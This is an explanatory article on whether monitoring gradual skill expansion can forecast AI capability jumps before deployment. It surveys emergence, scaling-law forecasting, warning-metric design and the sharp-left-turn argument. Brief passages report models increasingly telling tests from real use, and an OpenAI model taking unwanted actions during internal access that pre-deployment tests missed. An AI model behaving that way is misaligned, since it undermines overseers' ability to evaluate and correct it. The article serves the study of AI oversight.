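# Can Gradual Skill Expansion Be Monitored to Detect AI Capability Jumps Before Deployment?

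## What skill expansion, capability jumps and advance warning mean

Skill expansion means extending an AI model, through training or permitted use, to tasks close to those it already does. A developer trains a model on some tasks, tests it, adds neighbouring tasks and tests again. The developer, and any regulator who sees the results, then has a chance to notice a sharp gain in ability before people start using the model, but how likely they are to notice it is disputed.

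A company might train a model to fix bugs in computer programs, then extend it to writing patches, the finished repairs that go out to users, and later to reviewing code for security weaknesses. Each step is small, because a patch is a more polished bug fix and a security weakness is a bug that an outsider can exploit. Test scores rise a little each time. The ability to attack software is only a short step further, but nobody at the company has trained the model for it, and the company may have no test for it. Could the company have predicted this ability from the scores for fixing, patching and reviewing?

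That last step is not obvious, because finding a weakness and exploiting it are separate skills, as Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains, and an attacker needs both. Security review trains a model to find weaknesses. Whether it also makes the model better at exploiting them is a question of transfer, meaning a change in ability at one task caused by training on another. It is also a question of adjacency, meaning the closeness of two tasks, judged by how far ability at one goes with ability at the other or helps in learning it. Only measurement can show how close reviewing and exploiting are for a model, even though they are closely related for a programmer. At least one real case supports the worry that such skills will transfer. The news article *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model from Anthropic,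 acquired its security skills from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour, without any training on security tasks.

### How developers make and test a language model

A language model starts out as a mathematical function whose parameters are random numbers, and nobody enters facts or skills into it directly. According to CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, an algorithm adjusts the numbers to make the function more likely to turn inputs into the desired outputs, and people find out afterwards what the model can do.

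In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The training loss measures how badly the model predicts the text. It falls as training proceeds, and it also falls as models get larger, along a curve that researchers can extrapolate.

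After pretraining, developers adapt the model to particular kinds of work. In fine-tuning, they train it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as broken programs paired with repaired ones. In reinforcement learning, they let the model try tasks and reward good outputs, using either human ratings or an automatic check, such as whether the repaired program runs. Bengio and colleagues describe developers alternating between this kind of training and testing until the model meets their specifications. Most skill expansion happens at this stage, but developers can also expand an existing model's skills without training by giving it a new tool or permission to act where it previously could only advise.

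A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model at one moment of its training. A seed is the random starting point of a training run, and comparing runs that differ only in seed shows how much of an outcome is due to chance. With one seed, a researcher who sees a skill appear at step 40,000 cannot tell whether the training recipe or chance explains the timing. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses Pythia, a family of small open models with 154 checkpoints per run and, at the sizes studied, ten seeds per size.

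Developers track progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A capability is what a model can do when given a good prompt, tools and enough attempts, whether or not anyone has tested for it. Elicitation means trying to close the gap between a model's benchmark score and its capability by using better prompts, more tools, extra attempts and sometimes fine-tuning just for the test.

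However much effort testers spend, a test gives stronger evidence when a model shows a capability than when it doesn't. CFG's *AI governance challenges part 1*, an explainer from a European think tank, gives the example of a model that lies in one test out of a hundred, which is strong evidence that it can lie. If it never lies, the testers know only that it did not lie in those hundred situations. Likewise, the bug-fixing company knows a model can write a working exploit once it has written one, but a failed attempt doesn't show that it can't. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, which makes low scores even weaker evidence.

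Benchmarks also become too easy as models improve. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has built progressively harder cyber tests since 2023 to keep up, so a long record of scores often combines results from several different tests.

### Jumps across sizes, within a run and between releases

A capability jump is a gain much larger than expected from the earlier trend on an unchanged measure. A model that goes from poor to excellent in a year has not jumped if the trend predicted that improvement. People who argue about jumps often have different comparisons in mind, and evidence about one does not necessarily apply to another.

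The oldest argument is about jumps across model sizes. Researchers compare finished models of different sizes and look for a size at which a skill appears. The standard example is three-digit addition. As CSET recounts, models did it badly up to a certain scale, and then scores rose sharply. A much-cited 2022 paper, mainly by researchers at Google, called such abilities "emergent". Each point on a graph of these scores is a separate, fully trained model, so the graph doesn't show when during training a skill appeared.

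A jump within one training run is a sudden change in ability between checkpoints of a single model. Baherwani and colleagues gave Pythia models a simple repetition task, in which the model sees a sequence, sees it start again, and has to supply the next item. The probability the model gave to the right answer stayed very low, then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next. The point in training at which this happened varied with the random seed. Some of the smaller models never learned the task, but all ten did at the two largest sizes, 160 million and 410 million parameters. Larger models also learned it earlier on average.

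That result suggests how the two kinds of jump are connected. If small models learn a skill late or not at all, and large ones learn it early, then comparing finished models will show the skill appearing suddenly with size, even though the sudden change happened within individual training runs. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) draws a similar connection through the training loss, with performance on a hard task staying at chance until the loss falls below a threshold. The two accounts are slightly in tension. If the loss alone determined when a skill appears, runs of the same size with similar loss curves should acquire it at similar times, but Baherwani and colleagues found those times scattered. A true loss threshold would be very convenient for monitoring because developers already record the loss.

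The public and most regulators see jumps between successive releases, which are measured against a trend over calendar time. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, and by that index the best available models have advanced by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models (models that write out intermediate steps before answering) came out in September 2024. A release that lands well above such a trend is a jump. Mythos Preview did so on the cyber version of Epoch AI's index, where it was roughly seven months ahead of trend, with a 90% interval of three to thirteen months. A release can also be impressive without being a jump. METR (2026), an organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, ran the later Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before release and judged it a roughly on-trend advance. Yet the tasks were not hard enough for METR to put an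 upper limit on what the model could do. Both findings can hold because the trend measures only the size of each advance, and regular advances can still add up to a dangerous level of capability.

A release differs from its predecessor in many ways at once, including size, data, post-training, tools and the skill of the people testing it. A jump between releases may therefore consist of many ordinary gains that reached the public on the same day, without any sudden event in training. Only the developer, who has the checkpoints, could see those gains one at a time.

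Skill expansion happens mostly in post-training, between one release and the next, whereas the cleanest evidence on sudden learning comes from the pretraining of small models. Applying conclusions from that evidence to skill expansion involves an assumption, perhaps a reasonable one, that they also hold in post-training.

### Forecasting, detecting and the date of deployment

Forecasting a capability means predicting that it will appear, and preferably when, while detecting one means establishing that a model already has it. METR's work on Mythos 5 was detection, because the model was finished and METR was assessing what it could do. A forecast would have had to come during training or earlier, when the developer could still change the data, the tasks or the plan.

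Either job can be done before or after deployment, which can mean public release or internal deployment. Internal deployment is use of a model inside the company that built it, before or without public release. The gap between the two can matter, as with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic described as in heavy use among its own staff while it was not generally available. If the bug-fixing company tests its model the week before launch and finds that it writes exploits, it has detected the capability before public release, but not before internal deployment if its engineers have already been running the model on the company's own systems for two months.

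The usual ways of scoring a monitor don't distinguish forecasting from detecting. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this on a much smaller timescale, that of a single answer. Language models sometimes fall into a loop and repeat themselves until they hit the length limit. A monitor can label the finished answer as a loop, raise an alarm while the loop is running, or raise one before it starts, and only the last leaves time to prevent it. The researchers compared several monitors on a standard score for how well a classifier separates bad cases from good ones. All did nearly perfectly, including a rule that only checked whether the answer had reached the length limit. Every loop reaches the limit, so the rule is almost always right, but it can't give advance warning because the answer has already ended. The monitors differed once the researchers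 measured when each alarm came relative to the start of the loop. Their trained monitors typically gave their first alarm 137 to 232 tokens before the loop began on two models, and mostly after it had begun on a third.

Loops occur within a single answer, while capabilities form over weeks of training, so the numbers for loops do not transfer to capabilities. The lesson about scoring still applies. A test suite that correctly labels every dangerous model after training is finished may have no value for forecasting.

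### What a good warning needs

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, sets out a scoring scheme for warnings during training. The forecaster watches a run and may raise one alarm. Lead time is the interval between the alarm and the appearance of the capability:

lead time = (time the capability appears) − (time of the alarm)

An alarm that comes after the event earns nothing. A miss is a run in which the capability appears and no alarm came first or at all. A false alarm is a warning followed by no new capability, and the false-alarm rate is the share of runs without the capability in which the forecaster raised an alarm anyway. (Howe's own scheme reserves "miss" for runs with no alarm at all and scores late alarms as zero, which for a developer hoping to act comes to the same thing.)

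A monitor can easily do well on any one of these measures and still be useless. If it raises an alarm on the first day of every run, it misses nothing and has the longest possible lead time. A monitor that never raises an alarm has no false alarms, and if dangerous capabilities are rare, it will also be right nearly all the time. De Negri and colleagues point out this problem for their loops, which affect only a few percent of answers.

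Even a good monitor can produce mostly false alarms when dangerous capabilities are rare. Suppose a developer extends its models to 100 new tasks, and a dangerous capability follows in two cases. A monitor that misses nothing and has a false-alarm rate of 5%, the maximum Howe uses, would flag both dangerous cases and about five of the 98 harmless ones (98 × 0.05 = 4.9). About five in seven alarms would therefore be false. Staff who have halted two or three projects unnecessarily may stop responding to the alarms. How many false alarms are tolerable depends on how much harm a missed capability could do, and a developer might reasonably accept many to detect an ability to break into other people's software.

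Lead time is the easiest of these to overlook. Howe trained 30 small models that differed only in seed and tried to predict when each would learn to continue a repeated sequence. One alarm was based on a precursor, a measurable ingredient of a skill that forms before the skill shows in behaviour. Another was based on the training loss, with its threshold picked in hindsight to give it the best chance. Both alarms predicted the order in which the models learned the skill equally well, with a rank correlation of 0.977, where 1 is perfect. Howe originally planned to judge them by correlation alone, which would have shown a tie. But the precursor alarm came a median of 975 training steps ahead, about 15% of the run, while the loss alarm, which Howe calls "a nowcast, not a forecast", came 50 steps ahead.

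False alarms are the hardest to measure because counting them requires training runs in which the capability never appears. Howe created such runs, for instance by removing from the training data everything that would reward the skill. This is affordable with tiny models, but large models are expensive to train, and a company is unlikely to train several more that are designed not to learn the skill. A claimed false-alarm rate for a frontier model will therefore usually rest on evidence from elsewhere.

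The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, published by the United Nations in July 2026, describes a dilemma in which governments need evidence to act, but it may be too late by the time the evidence is clear. A warning is valuable to the extent that it gives them evidence while they can still act on it, and 50 training steps of warning does not help much with that.

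### Where researchers stand

The closest thing to an official judgement is the report by Bengio and colleagues, which drew on more than 100 experts and had an advisory panel with nominees from over 30 countries. They conclude that specific capabilities can emerge unpredictably even while overall performance improves steadily. The steady improvement is well documented. For six years, the length of software task that AI agents could complete with 80% success had been doubling about every seven months. Bengio and colleagues also report that researchers disagree about how unpredictable the jumps are, and do not yet know whether new prediction methods will make them easier to foresee.

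Models became sharply better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step, even though the models themselves had not changed. If capability means what a model can do with a good prompt, the models could already add large numbers, and the jump was in the testers' skill at eliciting that ability. Testing every training checkpoint with the old prompt would not have revealed the ability.

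Bengio and colleagues reviewed evidence published before December 2025, so they did not cover the later experiments by Howe and by Baherwani and colleagues. The newer work has made the disagreement more precise but has not ended it. Baherwani and colleagues find that when a small model acquires a skill depends largely on chance. This is compatible with Howe's finding that, once a training run is under way, the network's internals can be used to predict when the skill will appear.

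This uncertainty has led to three views of skill expansion. On the visible-growth view, gradual expansion keeps capability growth measurable and predictable, so the bug-fixing company's rising scores would give it adequate warning of what comes next. On the hidden-generalization view, gradual expansion builds general ability that task tests do not show until late, so the company could pass every review before producing a model that breaks into software. On the precursor view, the company could see the jump coming only if it measured the skills an attack requires as well as task scores.

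## The case that step-by-step expansion keeps growth visible

The visible-growth view depends on three assumptions. The first is that ability at related tasks rises together, so that a score on one task helps predict scores on the others. The second is that this rise is smooth on some measure the developer can take. The third is that each expansion is small enough that any surprises are also small and show up in testing before the next expansion starts.

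*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives one of the fullest versions of this argument. Much of Google DeepMind's safety plan in the paper rests on an assumption of "approximate continuity", which means that general ability should grow smoothly with computing power, data and research effort. The assumption does not extend to calendar time, because AI may speed up the research itself. It also allows some sudden gains, provided they stay within a narrow skill, are rare enough for a company to handle at reasonable expense, and do not take a model from incapable to reliable in one step.

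To support the claim that related abilities rise together, the plan cites an analysis by Ruan and colleagues of eight standard benchmarks across many model families. Three underlying factors explained the scores well. The largest, which looks like general competence, rose smoothly as training compute (the amount of calculation used in training) grew 100,000-fold. Capability indices like Epoch AI's depend on the same pattern, and economists make a similar assumption when they predict a country's next industry from its present ones.

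General competence is very different from the ability to write exploits, though. The plan also cites Owen, who found that forecasts of performance on broad benchmarks across a tenfold increase in compute could be off by up to 20 percentage points, and that individual tasks were often harder to predict than the overall score.

### Emergent abilities and the scoring rule

People who think step-by-step expansion keeps growth visible have had to answer a much-cited 2022 paper, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, by Wei, Tay and colleagues. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so, they argued, nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models.

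On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then improved sharply at about 2 × 10²² operations, in a model with 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models did the same at 10²³ operations and 68 billion parameters. If dangerous skills behave like this, a developer who expands a model in small steps will see almost no change in scores until the step at which the skill appears.

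In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, offered a more mundane explanation. The arithmetic test gives credit only when every digit is right. Suppose a model has to produce L tokens and gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. Then

probability that the whole answer is right = p^L

For an answer of 30 tokens, the formula gives:

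| Chance that each token is right | Wrong tokens per answer, on average | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 6 | 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 3 | 4% |
| 0.95 | 1.5 | 21% |
| 0.99 | 0.3 | 74% |

Raising per-token accuracy from 0.80 to 0.90 halves the errors but barely changes the whole-answer score. Raising it from 0.95 to 0.99 adds only four points per token but more than 50 points to the whole-answer score. A graph of the last column therefore shows a jump, even though the middle column shows the same model improving steadily.

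Small tests make the jump look even sharper. At 0.80 the model gets about one answer in 800 completely right, so it will most likely score zero on a 100-question test, and readers will conclude that it can't do the task at all.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on four GPT-3 models, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, which had to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When only exact answers counted, accuracy on longer answers jumped as the models got larger. The jump disappeared when the researchers counted wrong tokens in the same outputs instead. When they returned to exact answers but used many more questions, every model scored above chance. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under just two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice. Finally, they produced an "emergent"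 ability in small image-reconstruction networks by counting a picture as reconstructed only if its error fell below a cutoff.

The independence assumption is false, as noted in a footnote in the paper. Errors tend to cluster, and in the extreme case a model that gets 90% of its tokens right could get every token right in 90% of its answers and every token wrong in the rest. The formula still reproduces the shape of the published curves.

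Descriptions of the paper soon went further than its claims. Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, that there was no evidence of the whole being "greater than the sum of its parts", and CSET recounts that the science committee of the US House of Representatives described the 2022 findings as "debunked". In the paper, Schaeffer and colleagues say only that some claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages, and they expressly do not rule out real ones. Wei and colleagues had already written in 2022 that exact-match scoring may disguise gradual gains, and had shown that the loss on six emergent tasks was improving while the scores were still flat. But they could not work out from the improving loss when the scores would rise, which a monitor needs to know.

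### Testing and releasing in small steps

Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and teacher, argues in a 2024 letter, *Why Science-Fiction Scenarios of AI’s Emergent Behavior Are Likely to Remain Fictional*, that AI abilities, including harmful ones, grow gradually. People who keep testing their systems and deliberately attacking them to find weaknesses will therefore have "plenty of time" to spot trouble. Ng's five-year-old daughter had asked her three-year-old brother to lie about her hiding place, whispering so loudly that Ng heard her, and he expects AI deception to begin just as clumsily.

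Ng's historical examples are good. AlphaGo stunned the public by beating the Go champion Lee Sedol, but it followed years of gradual improvement in computer Go. ChatGPT surprised people who had not been following GPT-2 and GPT-3. In both cases, people who tracked the right measure were less surprised than people who followed the news. But smooth growth doesn't establish the further claim that there is "plenty of time", because a capability can grow smoothly and still go from harmless to dangerous between two quarterly reviews.

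OpenAI has based a release policy on the same belief. In an early statement on planning for artificial general intelligence, it argued that a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to understand what is happening, adapt, and put regulation in place. Its *How we think about safety and alignment*, from early 2025, argues that if the decisive advance came in one leap, developers could only rehearse for it and would have to treat today's models with more caution than their abilities warrant. OpenAI says it took that approach when it initially held back GPT-2. But if progress is continuous, the company argues, the best way to make the next model safe is to learn from people's use of the current one. It calls this iterative deployment. Google DeepMind's plan adds that a large number of users may discover an ability the developer missed.

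Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, objected to where this puts the burden of proof. According to Fortune (2025), he thought the post tilted the company towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. A developer can accept every premise about smooth growth and still think the next model should not be released until tests show it is safe.

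OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) restates the case using the company's own experience. OpenAI had given some staff monitored access to a model designed to work alone for long periods, and the model took kinds of unwanted actions that the pre-deployment tests had missed. The company paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, added a monitor that follows whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. When it replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity.

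In this episode, expanding in small steps worked about as well as anyone could hope. A limited expansion produced a small surprise, and the developer dealt with it before going further. The episode is much weaker evidence that testing gives warning before deployment, because internal use is deployment and the model had already passed the tests. OpenAI itself concludes that no fixed set of tests can reveal every behaviour in advance. The episode also concerned the model's tendencies at least as much as its capabilities.

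Even when a model is trained in small steps, its abilities can jump after release. Google DeepMind's plan notes that someone outside the company might find a new prompting method or tool that substantially improves models already on the market. Millions of users would then gain an untested ability at once.

### Do smooth measures predict, or only redescribe?

CSET points out that researchers devised the alternative measures, which show smooth growth, only after they had seen the jumps. Google DeepMind, whose plan otherwise relies on this work, concedes that the focus on such measures may be "hindsight bias".

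Anyone can invent a smooth measure, but a bad one is useless. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024) gives the example of adding 10 and 11. A digit-by-digit score rates the answers 22 and 11 equally because each has one digit wrong by one, even though 22 is off by 1 and 11 is off by 10. Someone who already understands addition can see that the score is poor, but nobody has that advantage with a skill that no model yet has.

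Smoother scoring doesn't always remove the jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested training checkpoints on two large multiple-choice exams, including MMLU. It measured accuracy, the probability the model assigned to the right answer, and the Brier score, which penalises the gap between the model's probabilities and the correct answer. All three measures improved only after the training loss fell below a certain point.

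Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, found that multiple-choice scores are hard to predict because they also depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options. They followed individual questions through five families of models. The raw log-probability of the right answer tracked compute closely, with a correlation above 0.75 for about 90% of questions on a typical benchmark. When they counted only the probability on the listed options, about 40% of questions had a correlation that high, and scoring answers as right or wrong weakened the relationship further. A model might raise its probability for the correct answer from 0.30 to 0.40 and still start getting the question wrong because its probability for one wrong option has risen from 0.20 to 0.45, so a forecaster has to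 predict both numbers. The Brier score, which had smoothed away LaMDA's jumps in the 2023 paper, did not restore the lost predictability.

So a fair test of the visible-growth view is whether measurements on smaller models give the right number for a larger model outside the fitted data. The best recent result is encouraging. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, ran 130 experiments at Apple, with models of up to 17 billion parameters, and fitted a simple curve to each of twelve benchmarks:

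−log Q = A / C^α

Q is the share of questions a model gets right, adjusted for guessing on multiple-choice questions. C is training compute, and A and α are constants fitted separately for each benchmark. The token arithmetic produces a curve of the same shape if the loss per token falls as a power law, which may partly explain why it works. The curve was fitted to smaller runs and then used to predict the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error was two percentage points, though it was between five and six on a set of school mathematics problems.

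Krajewski and colleagues, however, predicted scores directly from compute, and argue that going through a smooth intermediate measure is less accurate because the errors of the two stages compound. So the scores were predictable without the intermediate measure. They also fitted the curve only to runs that scored at least five points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. The curve therefore describes how a skill grows once it is under way, but it can't be used to predict when a skill now at zero will begin to grow, which is the case that worried Wei and colleagues.

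*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the fixed formula with a small neural network that predicts a model's future scores from its past scores and token-by-token losses. Its average error across 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, against 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve, and it also worked on tasks and model families it was not trained on. This is very good for everyday planning but weaker as evidence about jumps, because an extra error of 40 points on one task would raise the average by only 0.6 points.

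Smooth measures have done better at choosing between training datasets. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) compared 25 datasets. Measures based on the probability of the right answer, taken on tiny models, predicted how the datasets would rank for a one-billion-parameter model, using 0.01% of the compute needed for the larger model. However, a developer cannot learn from a ranking of datasets when a skill will appear.

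The main evidence on the other side is *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025), which re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported good predictability. Only 18 of them, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably as the pretraining loss fell. Sudden breakthroughs are only one of the five irregular patterns the paper lists, so the other 61% should not all be counted as jumps. The other four patterns are tasks that got worse, went up and down, were too noisy to read, or showed no trend.

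Their other finding matters more for skill expansion, because it showed that performance on the same task could follow a clean curve in one laboratory's experiments and rise and fall irregularly in another's, after changes as minor as the number of answer options. This may explain much of the difference between the two papers, since Krajewski and colleagues kept their model design and training recipe largely fixed. A company changes the recipe each time it extends its model to a new kind of task. It can still fit a curve within each stage of training, but it should check whether the curve from the bug-fixing stage holds in the security-review stage before relying on it.

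### When only the complete answer counts

Jason Wei, the lead author of the 2022 paper, later replied to the mirage argument in a blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. He argued that someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but giving it partial credit would be arbitrary and wouldn't measure what the person cares about. Partial credit has the same problem for exploits, because one that almost works doesn't get the attacker in.

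A defender of the visible-growth view can accept all this, because a measure such as wrong tokens only needs to help predict the score people care about. Wei agrees that a measure that did so would be very significant. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares the situation to an athlete training to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of the athlete's jump grows steadily while the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply, and a coach can measure the height. But it is difficult to find such a measure for a complicated task. Many real tasks require a long chain of correct steps, and people may not know how to break the task into measurable parts until somebody has solved it. CSET gives the example of a RAND study in which teams spent hundreds of hours drafting biological attack plans, some with a language model's help and some without. It is hard to say what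 continuous measure on smaller models would have predicted how large a model must be before its help becomes significant.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* reports finding only a few cases in the literature on emergence in which models went from chance to above 90% on a task. Its examples are GPT-3 on a set of mathematical word problems and GPT-4 on a puzzle chosen to trip models up, and each involved roughly a tenfold increase in compute or more. Most reported jumps were smaller than 50 points. The argument is that, because the worst harms require complex plans and reliable execution, a developer taking smaller steps should see an unreliable version of a dangerous skill first.

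That reply is strong for plans that a single mistake would ruin, but weaker for hacking. In the table above, a model with 0.90 per-token accuracy completes the task 4% of the time, which would look like failure on a benchmark. But an attacker who can make 50 independent attempts, and can tell when one has worked, would succeed about 87% of the time. An unreliable version of the skill does come first, as the argument says, but for some skills that version is already dangerous.

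### Abrupt changes inside a smooth average

The training loss is an average over a vast number of predictions, so many sudden changes at different times can add up to a smooth curve. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) looked for such changes by tracking individual examples and working out how much of each one's improvement came from the model's parameters moving in particular directions. They then grouped examples that improved at the same time and through movement in the same direction.

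In a small model learning to add three-digit numbers, grouping examples by their ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions. A finer method also picked out the skill of carrying a digit, which the ordinary curves had concealed. Similar hidden breakthroughs appeared in a model trained on English text, during stretches when the overall loss looked normal. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found that runs differing only in seed still fell into two separate groups on a continuous measure, so strict scoring does not always explain such splits.

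Averaging scores across easy and hard questions can also create an apparent threshold when each group improves more smoothly on its own, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026). The paper recommends checking whether a supposed jump still appears with a different metric, with a different prompt and within subgroups, and whether the model's internal mechanism changed.

The visible-growth view doesn't require every component skill to improve smoothly. Learning to carry digits is sudden but harmless, and Google DeepMind expects in its plan that most narrow jumps will be like that, because a model that suddenly improves at one part of a real task will still be limited by the parts it does badly. This protection weakens as fewer weak parts remain. Each round of the bug-fixing company's training has removed a weakness that would have hindered an attacker. Once exploit-writing is the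 only missing skill, a narrow jump in that skill is enough to make the model capable of the whole attack.

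## The case that step-by-step expansion hides what a model can do

The bug-fixing company could be surprised by its model even if none of the model's skills ever jumped. People who hold the hidden-generalization view give two arguments for this. The threshold argument is that a skill can improve steadily while its practical effects change almost at once. The generalization argument is that training on many narrow tasks can produce a general ability to solve problems, which the model can then use on tasks nobody trained it for or tested. A developer facing a threshold may already have the right measurements and only need to learn which value is dangerous, but one facing hidden generalization needs to test different tasks.

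### Steady gains and sudden changes in use

Suppose a company gains 1 whenever a model completes a task and loses 4 whenever the model fails without anyone noticing. If the model succeeds with probability p, the company can expect, per task,

value = p − 4 × (1 − p) = 5p − 4

which is zero when p is 0.80. At 75% reliability the company loses 0.25 on each task, so it keeps the work with its staff. At 85% it gains 0.25 on each task and has a reason to hand all of the work over. Reliability has risen by only ten points, perhaps exactly as the trend predicted, so there has been no capability jump. But the model's share of the work can go from nothing to everything.

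The threshold depends on the cost of failure. If an undetected failure costs c, the break-even reliability is c / (1 + c):

| Cost of an undetected failure | Break-even reliability | Value per task at 75% | Value per task at 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 80% | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| 19 | 95% | −4.00 | −2.00 |

The ten-point gain changes the decision only for the company that loses 4. A company that loses 1 or less was already using the model, and one that loses 19 still shouldn't use it.

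Coding agents, which write and run programs with little supervision, seem to have crossed a threshold like this in 2025. Early agents made compounding mistakes and didn't make experienced programmers faster. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 was somewhat useful in February. Nine months later, Claude Opus 4.5 was changing the way many programmers worked, though it was an ordinary improvement on earlier versions. Reliability may not fully explain this, since Ng points out that public perception of a technology can also shift abruptly for social reasons.

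Andy Jones, who works at Anthropic, makes the same point about horses. Engineers improved engines for about two centuries after 1700, and for the first 120 years horses were unaffected. Then, between 1930 and 1950, about 90% of the horses in the United States disappeared. Nobody could have predicted when this would happen from a graph of engine power alone, because it depended on when an engine became a better buy than a horse.

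Jones's other example is chess, where the numbers are easier to check. Engines have improved by about 50 points a year on the Elo scale, which chess players use to rate strength. In 2000, Jones says, a grandmaster could expect to win 90% of games against a computer, and ten years later could expect to lose 90%. On the Elo scale, a player rated d points above an opponent has

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

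with a draw counting as half. A lead of 200 points gives about 76%, and it takes a lead of about 382 to reach 90%. An engine therefore has to gain about 764 points to go from scoring 10% to scoring 90%, which takes 15 years at 50 points a year. Either engines improved faster than that in the 2000s or Jones's percentages are too neat. (IBM's Deep Blue had already beaten the world champion in 1997.) The rate itself holds up well for recent years. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), a survey of public records of discovery, finds that the chess program Stockfish has gained about 50 points a year since 2013 on fixed hardware.

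Chess is therefore a weaker example than it first appears. The curve is S-shaped, but at 50 points a year it is not very steep, and anyone following the ratings had years of notice. The change is sudden only for someone choosing between a grandmaster and an engine, say for advice on a move, who will switch completely once the two are about equal. Similarly, the bug-fixing company's graph may look smooth through the month when its customers stop checking the model's patches.

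Thresholds are more worrying when several skills matter at once. The visible-growth view depends on related abilities rising together. But if hacking, persuasion and AI research all rise with general competence, a model may become dangerous in all three within a short time, and a developer who hoped to study each danger separately could face them all in the same release. If one skill lags well behind, the developer has longer to study the others, but those will be more advanced by the time the last one becomes dangerous.

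### General problem-solving from narrow training

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made the best-known version of the generalization argument in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He predicted that some AI system would eventually begin to work very well far outside the conditions of its training, and called this a "sharp left turn". The AI Alignment Forum's *Sharp Left Turn* page defines the term as a scenario in which capabilities generalize across many domains during training while alignment, roughly the model's tendency to do what its developers intended, fails to generalize with them. A developer trying to foresee a capability jump needs to worry first about the generalization of capabilities.

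Soares argues that many different training tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully. These lessons share a simple structure, much as the same laws of arithmetic cover both pooling apples and dividing them. He therefore describes good general thinking as an "attractor well", something training tends to fall into from many starting points. A system that reaches it might master physics or bioengineering without being trained on its most impressive feats, just as humans reached the moon without evolution selecting them for rocket engineering. Soares does not think this requires an AI that rewrites itself, because humans outstripped other animals without being able to redesign their own brains.

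A made-up example shows why the change could be hard to see. Suppose a network can either learn a separate trick for each task, which uses one unit of its capacity per task, or learn a general method, which uses 20 units plus 0.1 for each task it is applied to. With ten tasks, the tricks use 10 units and the general method uses 21. With 30 tasks, the tricks use 30 and the general method uses 23. If training favours the solution that uses less capacity, the network will switch to the general method at around the 23rd task. Its scores on the first 22 tasks will hardly change, because the tricks already worked on them, and the gain will be in tasks it wasn't trained on.

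For the bug-fixing company, the general method might be working out what a program really does, rather than what its author intended. That helps with fixing, patching and reviewing code, and it is also most of what an attacker needs. The company has added one small task at a time, and the step where the model learned this method would have looked like any other.

This is the strongest form of the hidden-generalization view, but it depends on assumptions that may be false. Training doesn't always find the simplest solution, and a network may learn a general method bit by bit. Only experiments on narrow training can show how often the change happens and how far the new ability extends. The example also assumes that the company tests the model only on the tasks it was trained on. A company that also tested it on a varied set of tasks left out of training would have a fair chance of seeing those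 scores rise.

Most of the published criticism has been about evolution, which Soares calls the one real example we have of intelligence developing. Soares notes that humans departed sharply from the trends for animals on measures such as airspeed, altitude and carrying capacity. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, objects that this happened for a reason that doesn't apply to AI. Animals learn an enormous amount during their lives, but almost all of it is lost when they die, and evolution keeps only slight changes in the genes. Once humans could pass on what they had learned through culture, their abilities grew much faster than evolution alone would have allowed. AI training already keeps what a model learns from one step to the next, so on Pope's account there is no comparable lost learning to recover.

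*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* replies that explaining one development in human history is no reason to stop citing evolution altogether, and that the same standard would rule out most arguments from past cases. That seems right, but a single case with a plausible special cause is weak evidence for a prediction about a different process, and Pope's criticism still weakens the analogy despite the reply.

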